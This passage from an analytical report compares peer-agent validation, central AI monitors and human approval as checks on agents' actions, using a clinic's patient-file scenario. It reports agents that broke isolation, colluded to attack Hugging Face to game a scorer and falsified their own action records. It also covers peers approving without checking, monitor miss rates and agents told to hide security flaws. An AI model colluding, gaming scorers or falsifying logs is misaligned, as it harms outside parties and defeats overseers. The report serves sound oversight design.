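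Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues then ran 552,960 simulations in which only some agents enforced the rule. They measured the share of a violator's possible interactions in which it broke the rule. This share was 17.8 percentage points lower when half the agents were enforcers than when a tenth were. Refusing to recommend violators reduced it by 7.4 points on average, blocking them by 3.1 points, and telling others about violations by 0.3 points.

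Violators often escaped complete exclusion because at least half the agents in every simulation did not enforce the rule. These agents accepted any partner and recommended all their neighbours, so a violator could keep finding victims among them. An agent that disclosed a violation also identified itself as an enforcer to everyone on the path, including other violators, which then avoided it. In simulations with more rounds than agents, disclosure slightly increased violations.

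A gate has an advantage here if the proposer doesn't choose its own panel, because the proposer then cannot go to a more lenient partner. But if agents can choose their neighbours, or time their proposals for when a strict peer is offline, they can use a public record of who rejected what to decide whom to avoid. The clinic could hide individual votes from proposers but show them to its staff. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026), a design for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, suggests another compromise. Votes are anonymous, but each agent can verify cryptographically that its vote was counted correctly. This prevents retaliation but would make it harder for the clinic to notice that one peer keeps blocking a rival.

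### Approving together

The largest known case of agents joining in a forbidden activity happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research.

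Many of these agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get it to pass them anyway. METR found that agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Making them better at detecting violations would therefore not have helped.

At least one agent declined to take part after concluding that another had probably uploaded malicious datasets. The other 500 or so that used the message board can't all be counted as objectors, since many may have stopped running before the attack or joined the board after it. The agents had signals such as "veto" and "stop" but used them to coordinate their work. An agent that declined had no way to stop the others, though a single refusal would have stopped them if the gate had required unanimity.

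The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often a panel of peers would collude. Nobody had assigned these agents to check each other. They also weren't a random sample, because an agent usually went looking for a way to cheat after receiving an impossible task. The figure of 700 in 1,200 covers only agents that had already found the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. METR also had to rely heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts.

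METR found that the agents cooperated because they all stood to gain from the same cheat. The clinic would create a similar common interest if it rewarded all five agents for the total number of insurance claims they settled, since every peer would then benefit from approving the forty files. A peer's reward should depend on whether its verdict was correct, not on whether the proposal went through.

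Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to take part in experiments, because the results would help the group. This makes it doubtful that penalties on individual agents would always deter collusion. Four peers' votes also provide much less protection if all four accept instructions from a fifth agent, and one agent had a lot of influence over the others. METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work traceable to it.

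Finally, the agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. In He and Yu's design the proposer signs its evidence, but this would not prevent falsification, because a signature proves only who submitted the record. A trusted component outside the agent should therefore create the record, or at least keep its own copy.

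Peers may also favour a proposer without coordinating. Goel and colleagues and Kim and colleagues found that models were lenient towards similar models when marking answers to questions, but those marks did not decide whether an action went ahead. This leniency can come from a shared misunderstanding as easily as from loyalty.

The clinic could tell these explanations apart by submitting the same violation under different agents' names. If the peers approve it more often when it seems to come from a model like themselves, the name is affecting the verdict. The clinic would need roughly 700 cases under each name to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed violations from 10% to 15%, or fewer if every case appears under both names. Hiding the proposer's name would remove the most direct cause of favouritism, although the peers could often guess the proposer from the action itself, such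 as writing to an insurer.

### Approving without looking

A peer that never opens the consent file might do as much damage as one that colludes. The Ethereum blockchain had this problem in 2015. Its "miners" competed to produce the next block of transactions and were supposed to check each other's blocks by rerunning the programs in them. They were not paid for checking, and it delayed their own work, so a miner that skipped it gained a head start. But if many miners skipped it, the network would accept invalid results. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) called this the verifier's dilemma in *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer*.

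The same year, a version of the problem occurred on Bitcoin, where roughly half of the mining power was extending new blocks without fully checking them. In July, a small miner produced an invalid block, and others built several more on top of it before anyone corrected the error.

A simple model shows when a peer or its vendor saves money by skipping checks. Let c be the cost of a check, q the share of proposals that break the rule, s the chance that someone later discovers a wrong approval, and P the penalty. If a check always finds the violation, skipping is cheaper when

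c > q × s × P

He and Yu's high-risk checks cost about eight cents each. If one proposal in 1,000 is a violation and someone discovers half of the wrong approvals, checking is worthwhile only if the penalty is more than $160. The language model's vendor, rather than the model itself, might save the eight cents, for instance by limiting how much the model reads before it answers.

Larger panels can further weaken the incentive to check. If the clinic penalises a peer only when a forbidden action takes effect, an idle peer can rely on the others to prevent that. The table shows what happens to the clinic's panel, which needs three approvals from four peers, when some peers approve everything and the rest each err independently 10% of the time. The arithmetic is the same whether the peers that approve everything are idle or colluding with the proposer.

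| Peers that approve everything | Unsafe approvals | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 5.2% |
| One | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Two | 19% | 1% |
| Three | 100% | 0% |

With one idle peer, the other three still stop 97% of violations, so the idle peer would rarely be penalised. False rejections also fall as more peers stop checking, so managers who see mainly delays and complaints would think the panel was improving.

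The peers could instead punish each other for failing to check. The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied this kind of arrangement in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), and *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* (Sobkowicz, 2003) restates and extends his work. In Axelrod's first simulation, 20 players could gain by breaking a rule, which harmed everyone else. Other players could punish them, but lost something by doing so. The most successful strategies spread over 100 generations. At first, punishment made violations rare. But players who never punished avoided this loss, so punishment gradually disappeared and violations returned. In two of the five runs, almost everyone ended up breaking the rule.

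Axelrod then let players punish anyone who had failed to punish a violator, a rule he called a metanorm. With this rule, every run ended with players punishing violations and almost nobody committing them.

This result depended on assuming that each player was as willing to punish idle bystanders as to punish violators. When Sobkowicz let these two tendencies evolve separately in large populations where everyone could observe everyone else, the willingness to punish bystanders fell to zero. Punishing bystanders lowered a player's own payoff, and nobody punished players who didn't do it. Adding a rule against that failure would create the same problem for the new rule, as Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues also point out.

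Sobkowicz also simulated 2,000 agents that could observe only their neighbours. The outcome depended largely on whether the penalty for not watching exceeded the loss from watching. When that loss was two-thirds of the penalty, agents remained fairly vigilant. When it was five-thirds, they became less vigilant, and many broke the rule even where the punishment for breaking it was much larger than the gain.

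The number of neighbours mattered too. If each neighbour punishes a violation with probability p, a violator with N neighbours expects to pay only

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

of the full penalty. With p at 10%, this is 41% for an agent with five neighbours and 88% for one with 20. An agent in a sparse part of a hospital group's network would therefore have less to fear than one with many neighbours.

A gate can avoid the endless chain of punishers because part of it is ordinary code. That code can test the peers and suspend those that fail, and it has no incentive to skip the tests. The clinic's staff still have to supply the tests and check that the code runs them.

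### Agents without memory or money

Penalties usually work by giving the offender a reason to behave differently next time. Many AI agents have no memory between tasks, so a peer that has been suspended may not know about it later. Johnson concludes that the system has to enforce sanctions itself, by limiting what the agent can do. These limits contain the damage even if they don't deter any agent. The system also notifies the agent's operator, who can repair or withdraw the agent.

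An agent also doesn't need to remember its own reputation if the gate stores its record and gives its vote less weight. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared platform called Cairn, which likewise keeps ratings outside the individual agents. Agents consult other users' ratings of a tool or data source before using it and submit their own ratings with evidence afterwards. Older ratings count for less, which would also stop mistakes from accumulating forever.

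Johnson tested his design in a simulation with 100 agents that followed simple programmed behaviours and did not use language models. In the milder scenario, 40% were honest, 15% were "lazy" agents that approved everything, and 10% copied the voter with the highest reputation. The rest were malicious, faulty or strategic. Five agents reviewed each of 1,000 entries for the knowledge base, about half of which were good.

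The table shows the share of accepted entries that were good. In the harsher scenario, only 25% of agents were honest.

| Method | Milder scenario | Harsher scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 50.9% | 43.0% |
| Simple majority vote | 79.1% | 74.0% |
| Full design | 82.6% | 80.7% |
| Full design without reputation | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Full design without hidden votes | 74.4% | 72.1% |

Hidden votes helped most, because they stopped agents from copying each other. Reputation also helped, especially when fewer agents were honest. But the design was still far from reliable enough to serve as a gate. Its figures for the milder scenario imply that it accepted about a fifth of the entries that weren't good, compared with about a quarter under a majority vote. Many of those entries were only mediocre, so accepting them isn't quite the same as approving a forbidden action.

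The simulation doesn't show whether sanctions work, because none was ever triggered, according to Johnson. Removing them left every result unchanged. But he also reports that 3.3% of honest and faulty agents received a serious sanction in the milder scenario, and he gives the same figure for the version without sanctions, so it is unclear what that figure measures.

Two features of the design would be dangerous in a gate. The first is that an uncontroversial entry becomes active if nobody objects within a few hours. Johnson argues that agents that approve everything therefore have no effect, since the system doesn't count approvals. But an entry also passes if every reviewer is idle. People can retract a bad entry from a knowledge base later, but the clinic can't get files back from the insurer, so a reviewer's silence there has to count as refusal.

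The other is how agents earn their reputation. In the simulation, a vote normally counts as correct if it agrees with the weighted majority, with some random noise added. An agent that approved a bad entry loses reputation only if someone successfully disputes the entry.

At the clinic, this could reward a peer that doesn't check. Suppose again that 1% of proposals are violations, and that one of five peers approves everything while the other four check honestly but are wrong 10% of the time. Under a majority vote, the idle peer would agree with the result about 99% of the time and each honest peer about 90% of the time. The idle peer would earn the best reputation and, in a weighted vote, the most influence. Johnson acknowledges that his argument for reputation is circular, since it assumes that honest agents already hold most of the voting weight.

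Planted test cases avoid this because the clinic can compare each vote with a known answer. The clinic could add invented proposals that clearly break the rule, record how each peer votes, and make sure the gate never carries them out. If the clinic plants 2% of the cases and scores every planted one, the penalty needed to make an eight-cent check worthwhile falls from $160 to $4.

A single missed violation is weak evidence that a peer is skipping checks, because even an honest peer misses 10% of violations. A peer that skips half its checks misses 55%. If the clinic suspends any peer that misses nine or more of 30 planted violations, it will wrongly suspend an honest peer about 0.2% of the time and fail to suspend one that skips half its checks about as rarely. The clinic should also plant permitted proposals, because otherwise a peer could pass by rejecting everything.

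This works on an agent without memory because the clinic stops counting the votes of peers that fail, and doesn't rely on them to learn anything. A lack of memory may help, since the agent can't learn from one case to the next which proposals are tests. But the vendor could learn this from its logs, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident pooled what they discovered about their scorer. The clinic would therefore need to give the invented patients realistic records and replace those records often. Some tests should also involve large or unusual transfers, in case a peer checks routine proposals carefully but dishonestly approves valuable ones.

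Deposits are harder to use because an agent owns nothing to lose. The money would have to come from its vendor, which might then have a reason to make the agent check properly. But losing the deposit only for wrong approvals would encourage the vendor to make the agent reject every doubtful case. The deposit also has to be large compared with what the vendor could gain by cheating, which might be a rival's whole contract.

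None of these methods works if a suspended agent can return under a new name. Johnson gives newcomers the minimum voting weight and doesn't let them review entries until they have built up a record, but admits that the wait is a weak barrier against a patient attacker. The clinic's register of its own five agents would be a stronger barrier. The clinic should also reset an agent's record whenever the vendor changes the underlying model, because the old test results are for the previous model.

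## Compared with a central checker and with human approval

Peer validation requires somebody to run the planted tests, keep the register of agents and suspend the peers that fail. If a clinic needs a trusted component for this, the same component could judge every proposal without peers. Alternatively, a member of staff could approve each proposal. Companies already use both alternatives with coding agents, so we know more about them than about peer validation.

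### One checker for every agent

A central checker is a single component, run by one party, that judges every agent's proposals. Its main advantage is that every agent's disclosures and payments already pass through it, so it can track their combined effect without the common record that peers would need. It can also interpret an unclear consent form the same way for every patient.

Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a current product of this kind from a British AI safety company. Watcher Live monitors coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex and blocks dangerous actions before they run. It works in three stages:

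1. Fixed rules approve or deny the obvious cases, such as actions that only read. In Apollo's own traffic, they settle 55% of actions.
2. A fast, cheap language model reads the rest and passes on anything doubtful, about 6% of all actions.
3. A stronger model scores those actions from 1 (benign) to 10 (catastrophic). By default, Watcher blocks an action that scores 6 or more, or refers it to the user.

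For every 1,000 actions, this takes about 450 calls to the cheap model and 60 to the strong one. Four peers judging every action would need 4,000 calls, or 1,800 if the same fixed rules screened the actions first. Apollo estimates that Watcher adds 3–5% to an agent's cost and 6–8% to its running time.

In Apollo's tests, Watcher flagged 92.9% of actions with a severity of 8 to 10 and blocked none with a severity of 1 to 3. All the misses had a severity of 8. That level includes moving internal data out of its trusted environment without authorisation, which is roughly what the clinic is worried about. The 1,965 test actions came from real coding sessions into which Apollo had inserted failures. Apollo used its evaluations to choose the models and thresholds and reports no separate test set, so Watcher may do worse on new cases.

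The staged design keeps false alarms and costs low, but it misses any violation that either model misses, because it blocks an action only if both flag it. If the cheap model missed 3% of violations and the strong one missed 5% of the rest, about 8% would get through. If either model could block an action alone and their errors were independent, only 0.15% would get through.

Even a central checker may not see everything. Apollo found that more context almost always improved the verdicts, but that leaving out the outputs of the agent's tools saved a lot of money and reduced accuracy only slightly, which it calls a reasonable compromise. At the clinic, however, the result of a query to the consent register is a tool output, so a checker that skipped tool outputs would read the billing agent's description of the patients' consent without seeing what the register returned.

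Watcher's default standard also differs from the clinic's rule. Apollo defines severity as the user's loss of control over the agent, and an explicit instruction from the user lowers the score. If a manager told the billing agent to send the forty files, Watcher would therefore score the action as less severe by default, even though the patients would be no better off. An administrator can add rules and apply them to every agent at once, which makes it easy for one person to correct a bad rule but also to weaken a good one.

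The usual objection to a central checker is that one compromise or blind spot affects every decision. If an insurer found wording that got one forbidden transfer approved, it could reuse that wording with every agent in a hospital group. But a central checker can contain several models. Watcher's default settings combine an OpenAI model with an Anthropic model, and He and Yu's panel of judges also worked under a single trusted control plane. A clinic can therefore have different model families, secret votes and a rule-based veto without peer validation.

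Peers may still have information that a central checker lacks. The correspondence agent, for example, may have access to a message a patient sent this morning, although the clinic could also give the central checker access to those messages. Also, no single owner can switch off a check that several companies' agents carry out. This matters little to the clinic, which owns the whole system, but it could be decisive for competitors who don't trust each other to run the checker.

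A buyer can't judge a single supervisor by its reputation either. *ReplayRCA* (2026) compared five models that supervised other agents while they worked. Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, tied for first. They reasoned longest, producing about 5,900 and 8,700 tokens per check, compared with about 1,000 for GPT-6.1 Sol at its highest setting. The supervisors raised a false alarm in 21 of the 149 cases where the agent's run succeeded.

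### A filter that reads labels

A central filter can be much faster if somebody has already labelled what it has to judge. In *Ethical Coordination of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, de Curtò, de Zarzà and Calafate (2026) simulated 30 agents that repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours in a network. A central model wrote candidate messages to persuade them to cooperate, and the experimenters added manipulative ones. A "constitutional" filter rejected every candidate that was labelled "fear", "exaggerated" or "misleading", or whose intensity was too high, and chose the best of the rest. The filter took less than a microsecond per decision.

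The system's score was the product of four numbers:

score = cooperation × autonomy × integrity × fairness

The system scored 0.176 with the filter and zero without it. This difference follows largely from the definitions, because integrity is zero whenever the chosen message is labelled "misleading", and the filter rejects messages with that label. The filter did not itself detect whether a message was misleading, which is the hard part of the clinic's problem.

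De Curtò and colleagues also report an "autonomy paradox", in which agents without the filter resisted manipulation more strongly than agents with it (0.856 against 0.728), yet their system still scored zero for integrity. They conclude that a system cannot rely on the agents' own defences to protect its integrity. This result does not count strongly against peer validation, because the agents could not veto a message. They could only decline to be persuaded by it, and the integrity score depended on which message the system sent, whether or not anyone believed it.

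### When people approve every action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user to approve every file change and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that this kept users from starting a large task and walking away. In August 2026, the company changed the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans so that a classifier, acting as a central checker, reviews each action instead of the user.

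Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of the prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them. This suggests that they read plans more closely than individual commands. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe.

Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did no harm, because only the text was different.) The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of them. Anthropic's figures also show how the two sets of verdicts overlapped:

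| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the clinic had used both checks and let either one block a command, the testers would have caught six dangerous commands that the classifier missed, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers also became less careful during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

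One reason for caution is that the testers had nothing to lose, whereas a developer might look harder at a command that affects her own database. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this experiment, so we have only one of the two error rates. Finally, the commands were technical hazards, so the experiment didn't test ethical judgements such as deciding what a patient had consented to.

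Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the agent, built the classifier, and advertises that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. According to the software developer Simon Willison, Cat Wu of Anthropic said a month before the results came out that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", but the results showed that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

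Anthropic's comparison of real sessions agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

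Outside firms also tested the classifier. Apollo attacked it with synthetic failures, Anthropic strengthened it, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo is independent of Anthropic but has a commercial interest, since it sells Watcher, which uses an Anthropic model by default. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* records a similar project with OpenAI in September 2026. Trajectory Labs tried 720 attacks that hid malicious instructions in the material Claude was reading, and none succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the same models without the classifier, so this test shows very little about the value of a gate.

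People also bypass their own approval checks. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Staff at a busy clinic would be tempted to do the same.

Human approvers may still have knowledge that the other arrangements lack. A receptionist may remember that a patient phoned to withdraw her consent, and a doctor can see that the rule should not stop an emergency ward from getting an unconscious patient's records. Neither Anthropic's experiment nor its session data measured this kind of knowledge.

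### Whether a second person checks independently

Hospitals have long asked two nurses to check certain medicines, so they provide a good test of whether a second checker adds a second opinion. A children's hospital in Sydney required nurses to check most medicines separately, without telling each other what to expect. Observers who followed 298 nurses saw an independent check for only 36 of the 3,563 doses that needed one. For 92.5% of these doses, one nurse first shared some of the information the other was supposed to verify. Errors, many of them minor, were about as common with a double-check as without one (72 and 71 per 100 doses).

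*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of 13 studies, found too little evidence to say that two checks are better than one. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, all 29 errors that nurses could still have stopped at the double-check reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses discussed the mistaken step without recognising the mistake.

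One explanation is that the checks weren't independent. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial published in March 2026, tested this by having 82 nurses carry out proper independent checks in a simulation with planted errors. Single nurses detected 66.3% of the errors and pairs detected 77.7%. If the second nurse had caught errors at the same rate and independently of the first, the pairs would have detected 88.6%.

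Double-checking helped only experienced nurses, whose detection rate rose from 63.2% to 82.5%. Nurses with less than five years' experience detected 73.0% alone and 67.0% in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. They did markedly worse as the first checker of a pair than alone, an effect psychologists call social loafing. Double-checking also took about five minutes longer per set of medicines. Some hospitals may be able to stop it with little effect on errors. Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* cites a study of 4,417 children in which errors did not increase over 40 months after mandatory double-checks for high-risk medicines ended.

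A peer that reads the billing agent's argument before opening the consent file isn't checking independently, just as a nurse isn't if her colleague has already told her the name of the drug. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* points out that a completed record of a double-check doesn't show that the second nurse checked independently. Similarly, a log with four approvals doesn't show that the peers did.

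Software has an advantage here because a gate can withhold the billing agent's reasons and the other peers' votes every time, whereas a ward has to rely on nurses not talking to each other. It seems to be an open question whether language models also make less effort when they know others will check.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. Lawmakers have postponed the requirement to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some in education, hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that fall under Annex I, such as certain medical devices, it now applies from 2 August 2028.

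Agent peers cannot provide this oversight, because the article specifies "natural persons". But it doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. The European Commission says in a non-binding summary that people must be able to monitor, interpret and override the system, and must be aware that they may rely on it too much. A billing agent may not count as high-risk. If the clinic's agents did, peers could probably decide routine cases as long as trained staff could monitor and understand their decisions, overrule them and stop the system.

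The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, for example when a camera system matches a face in a crowd to a list. Under the EU AI Act, the organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, so confirmation by two agents and one person would not be enough. The requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, which are probably among the main uses, where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate.

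The law is less specific about how independent the two people must be. According to a recital of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they may come from the same organisation and one may be the system's operator. An operator who suggests a match before her colleague looks at the picture would repeat what happened in Sydney.

Regulators also have to decide how to test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether the oversight works. The Sydney hospital had a detailed policy that nurses appeared to follow, so it might well have passed a checklist.

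### Sending only some cases to a person

A clinic could combine peer validation with human approval by letting peer agents decide routine proposals and sending the rest to staff. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as moving a person from "in the loop", where she approves each decision, to "on the loop", where she steps in for exceptions.

Calling a person whenever the peers disagree selects cases for review less well than one might expect. Suppose ten of 1,000 proposals break the rule, and four peers each err independently 10% of the time.

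| What goes to a person | Cases | Violations among them |
|---|---|---|
| Every proposal | 1,000 | 10 |
| Any disagreement | 344 | 3.4 |
| Two votes against two | 49 | 0.5 |

The staff have much less to read, but in every row only about one case in a hundred is a violation, because the peers are equally likely to split over a permitted proposal and a forbidden one. A reviewer would therefore still approve nearly everything, which is how people get into the habit of approving without checking.

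Referring ties to a human reviewer can make the gate less safe. With a quorum of three out of four, a tie normally counts as a refusal, and 0.4% of violations get through. If ties went to a reviewer who caught only 13.6% of violations, like Anthropic's testers, 4.6% would get through. If the reviewer caught 90%, 0.9% would get through. But false rejections would fall from about 5% to less than 1%, provided that the reviewer approved nearly all the permitted cases. The clinic should therefore test its human reviewers with planted violations too.

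How the case is presented to the reviewer also matters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), who gave participants pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, because they anchored on the number. A reviewer at the clinic should probably read the consent record and form a view before seeing how the peers voted.

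Referring only disputed actions to staff would also miss errors that all the peers share, such as mistaking the privacy notice for consent. Large, irreversible actions, such as sending forty patients' files to an insurer, should therefore be referred however the peers vote. Staff could also review a random sample of unanimous approvals.

Current products already refer some cases to people. Claude Code returns to manual approval after its classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in one session, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. People may consider these rare requests more carefully than frequent prompts, as the higher rejection rate for plans suggests, but Anthropic hasn't published a test of this.

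Referral also gives the clinic somebody who can answer for a decision. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes recording every automated decision together with the version of the model that made it, so that a responsible person can review and reverse it. That person's rulings on unclear cases then become a record the system can learn from. Reversing a decision would work well for a misdirected appointment, but not for files the insurer already has.

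However, holding someone responsible takes more than a name in a log. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a stricter test, in which a system's behaviour must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. A clerk who approved a transfer after 50 other prompts might not meet that test. Responsibility is even harder to assign when peer agents from three vendors have voted, because each vendor can say that its agent's approval wasn't decisive. The clinic would need to settle in its contracts who is responsible.

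### Pools of supervisors

Overman and Bayati study in two papers how people can keep control of an agent without checking everything it does. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the agent chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while a person chooses at the same time whether to trust or oversee it. The person can change the action only if the agent has asked and the person has chosen to oversee.

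Their main guarantee applies when the two sides' incentives have a particular form, called a Markov potential game. There must be a single function Φ such that, whenever the agent or the person changes strategy,

change in that side's own expected payoff = change in Φ

If this condition and another about the burden of asking both hold, an agent that gains from acting alone more often cannot make the person worse off by doing so. The designer has to create these incentives. If the clinic rewarded the billing agent for settled claims and ignored patients' privacy, the agent could gain at the patients' expense, and the guarantee would not apply.

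Nobody can override an agent that doesn't ask, so this arrangement is not a gate. Overman and Bayati deliberately excluded overrides to study what makes an agent defer. In their main experiment, the agents learned to ask at risky moments and committed fewer safety violations, but a second language model took the person's place.

Their later method does not depend on the agent's willingness to ask. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have a pool of supervisors compare each possible action a with a safe default a₀, such as doing nothing. If supervisor i gives an action the score qᵢ, the penalty is

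Δ(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

The system then chooses the action with the highest value of U(a) − λΔ(a), where U is the agent's own score for the action and λ sets how cautious the system is. For example, suppose three supervisors each score "send nothing" at 0.9, and score "send the forty files" at 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. Δ for sending the files is then 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.4. If the agent scores sending the files 0.7 higher than sending nothing, the system sends nothing whenever λ is above 0.5. A strong objection therefore counts for more than a mild one, unlike in a simple vote. But the penalty ignores the direction of the difference, so it also discourages actions that the supervisors consider better than the default.

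The system adjusts λ as it learns about violations:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is 1 if the last action was a violation and 0 if it wasn't, α is the violation rate the operator will tolerate, and η controls the size of each step. With α at 5% and η at 0.3, one violation raises λ by 0.285 and each safe action lowers it by 0.015. In the long run, this keeps the average violation rate at or below α, even if the agent's circumstances change.

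Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 real software problems. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three solutions to each, and half the time it had instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. The supervisors were ten calls to a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each given the solution and four random files from the project.

| Setting | Solutions with a hidden flaw | Problems solved |
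|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal solution | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No supervision | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The weaker supervisors kept the stronger agent close to each target, but with a target of 5%, the system kept only 2.3 of the 17 percentage points by which the unsupervised agent beat the minimal solution. A majority vote with an adjustable threshold did about as well as the new method in stable conditions. When the share of sabotaged solutions jumped from 20% to 80%, the vote let through far more than its target, while the new method stayed within about two percentage points of it.

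They also tried the method on text adventure games in which people had marked the unethical choices. Five supervisors assessed harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. In one game, violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9%, against a target of 10%, and the agent's reward fell from 54 to 49. This is one of the few tests in which a group of models applied explicitly ethical standards before an action took effect.

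The difficulty for the clinic is that the system learns only from violations that have already happened and that somebody has noticed. After a long run of safe actions, λ keeps falling until the system takes risks again. With a target of zero, λ could never fall, and after enough violations the system would always choose the default. Overman and Bayati themselves consider the method less suitable for rare catastrophes than for controlling an average rate. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Blueprint for Keeping Humans in Control of AI* describes the supervisors as human or AI, but the experiments used only AI models, so they don't show how people would perform in such a pool.

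### The three arrangements side by side

In the table, "measured" means somebody has tested the point, though seldom on a rule like the clinic's. "Argued" means it follows from the design or from reasoning, and "unknown" means there is neither a test nor an argument. The error rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the arrangements.

| | Peers | Central checker | Human approval |
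|---|---|---|---|
| What the checker sees | Argued: its own records and whatever other agents share | Argued: every agent's proposals, and tool outputs if the operator pays for them | Argued: facts outside the system, but often only a short prompt about the action |
| Violations let through | Measured for separate judges: 0.3% (He and Yu). Unknown for agents that also do other work | Measured by the sellers: 7% of severe actions (Apollo Research), 11% of dangerous commands (Anthropic) | Measured: 86% of dangerous commands (Anthropic) |
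| How it fails | Measured: shared errors. Argued: collusion and idle approval | Argued: one compromise or blind spot affects every agent | Measured: attention falls during a session, and users switch the check off |
| Time and money | Measured for separate judges: 1.5 to 4 seconds and up to eight cents per check (He and Yu) | Measured: 3–5% more cost and 6–8% more time (Apollo Research) | Measured for nurses: five extra minutes for a second check. Unknown for agents' proposals |
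| Who answers for a mistake | Unknown when the peers come from several vendors | Argued: the operator, and perhaps the seller under its contract | Argued: the person who approved, if she understood the action and could stop it |
| Who can change the rule | Argued: whoever controls the gate, and any vendor that updates a peer's model | Argued: one administrator or the seller, for all agents at once | Argued: the organisation, though each reviewer can make exceptions |
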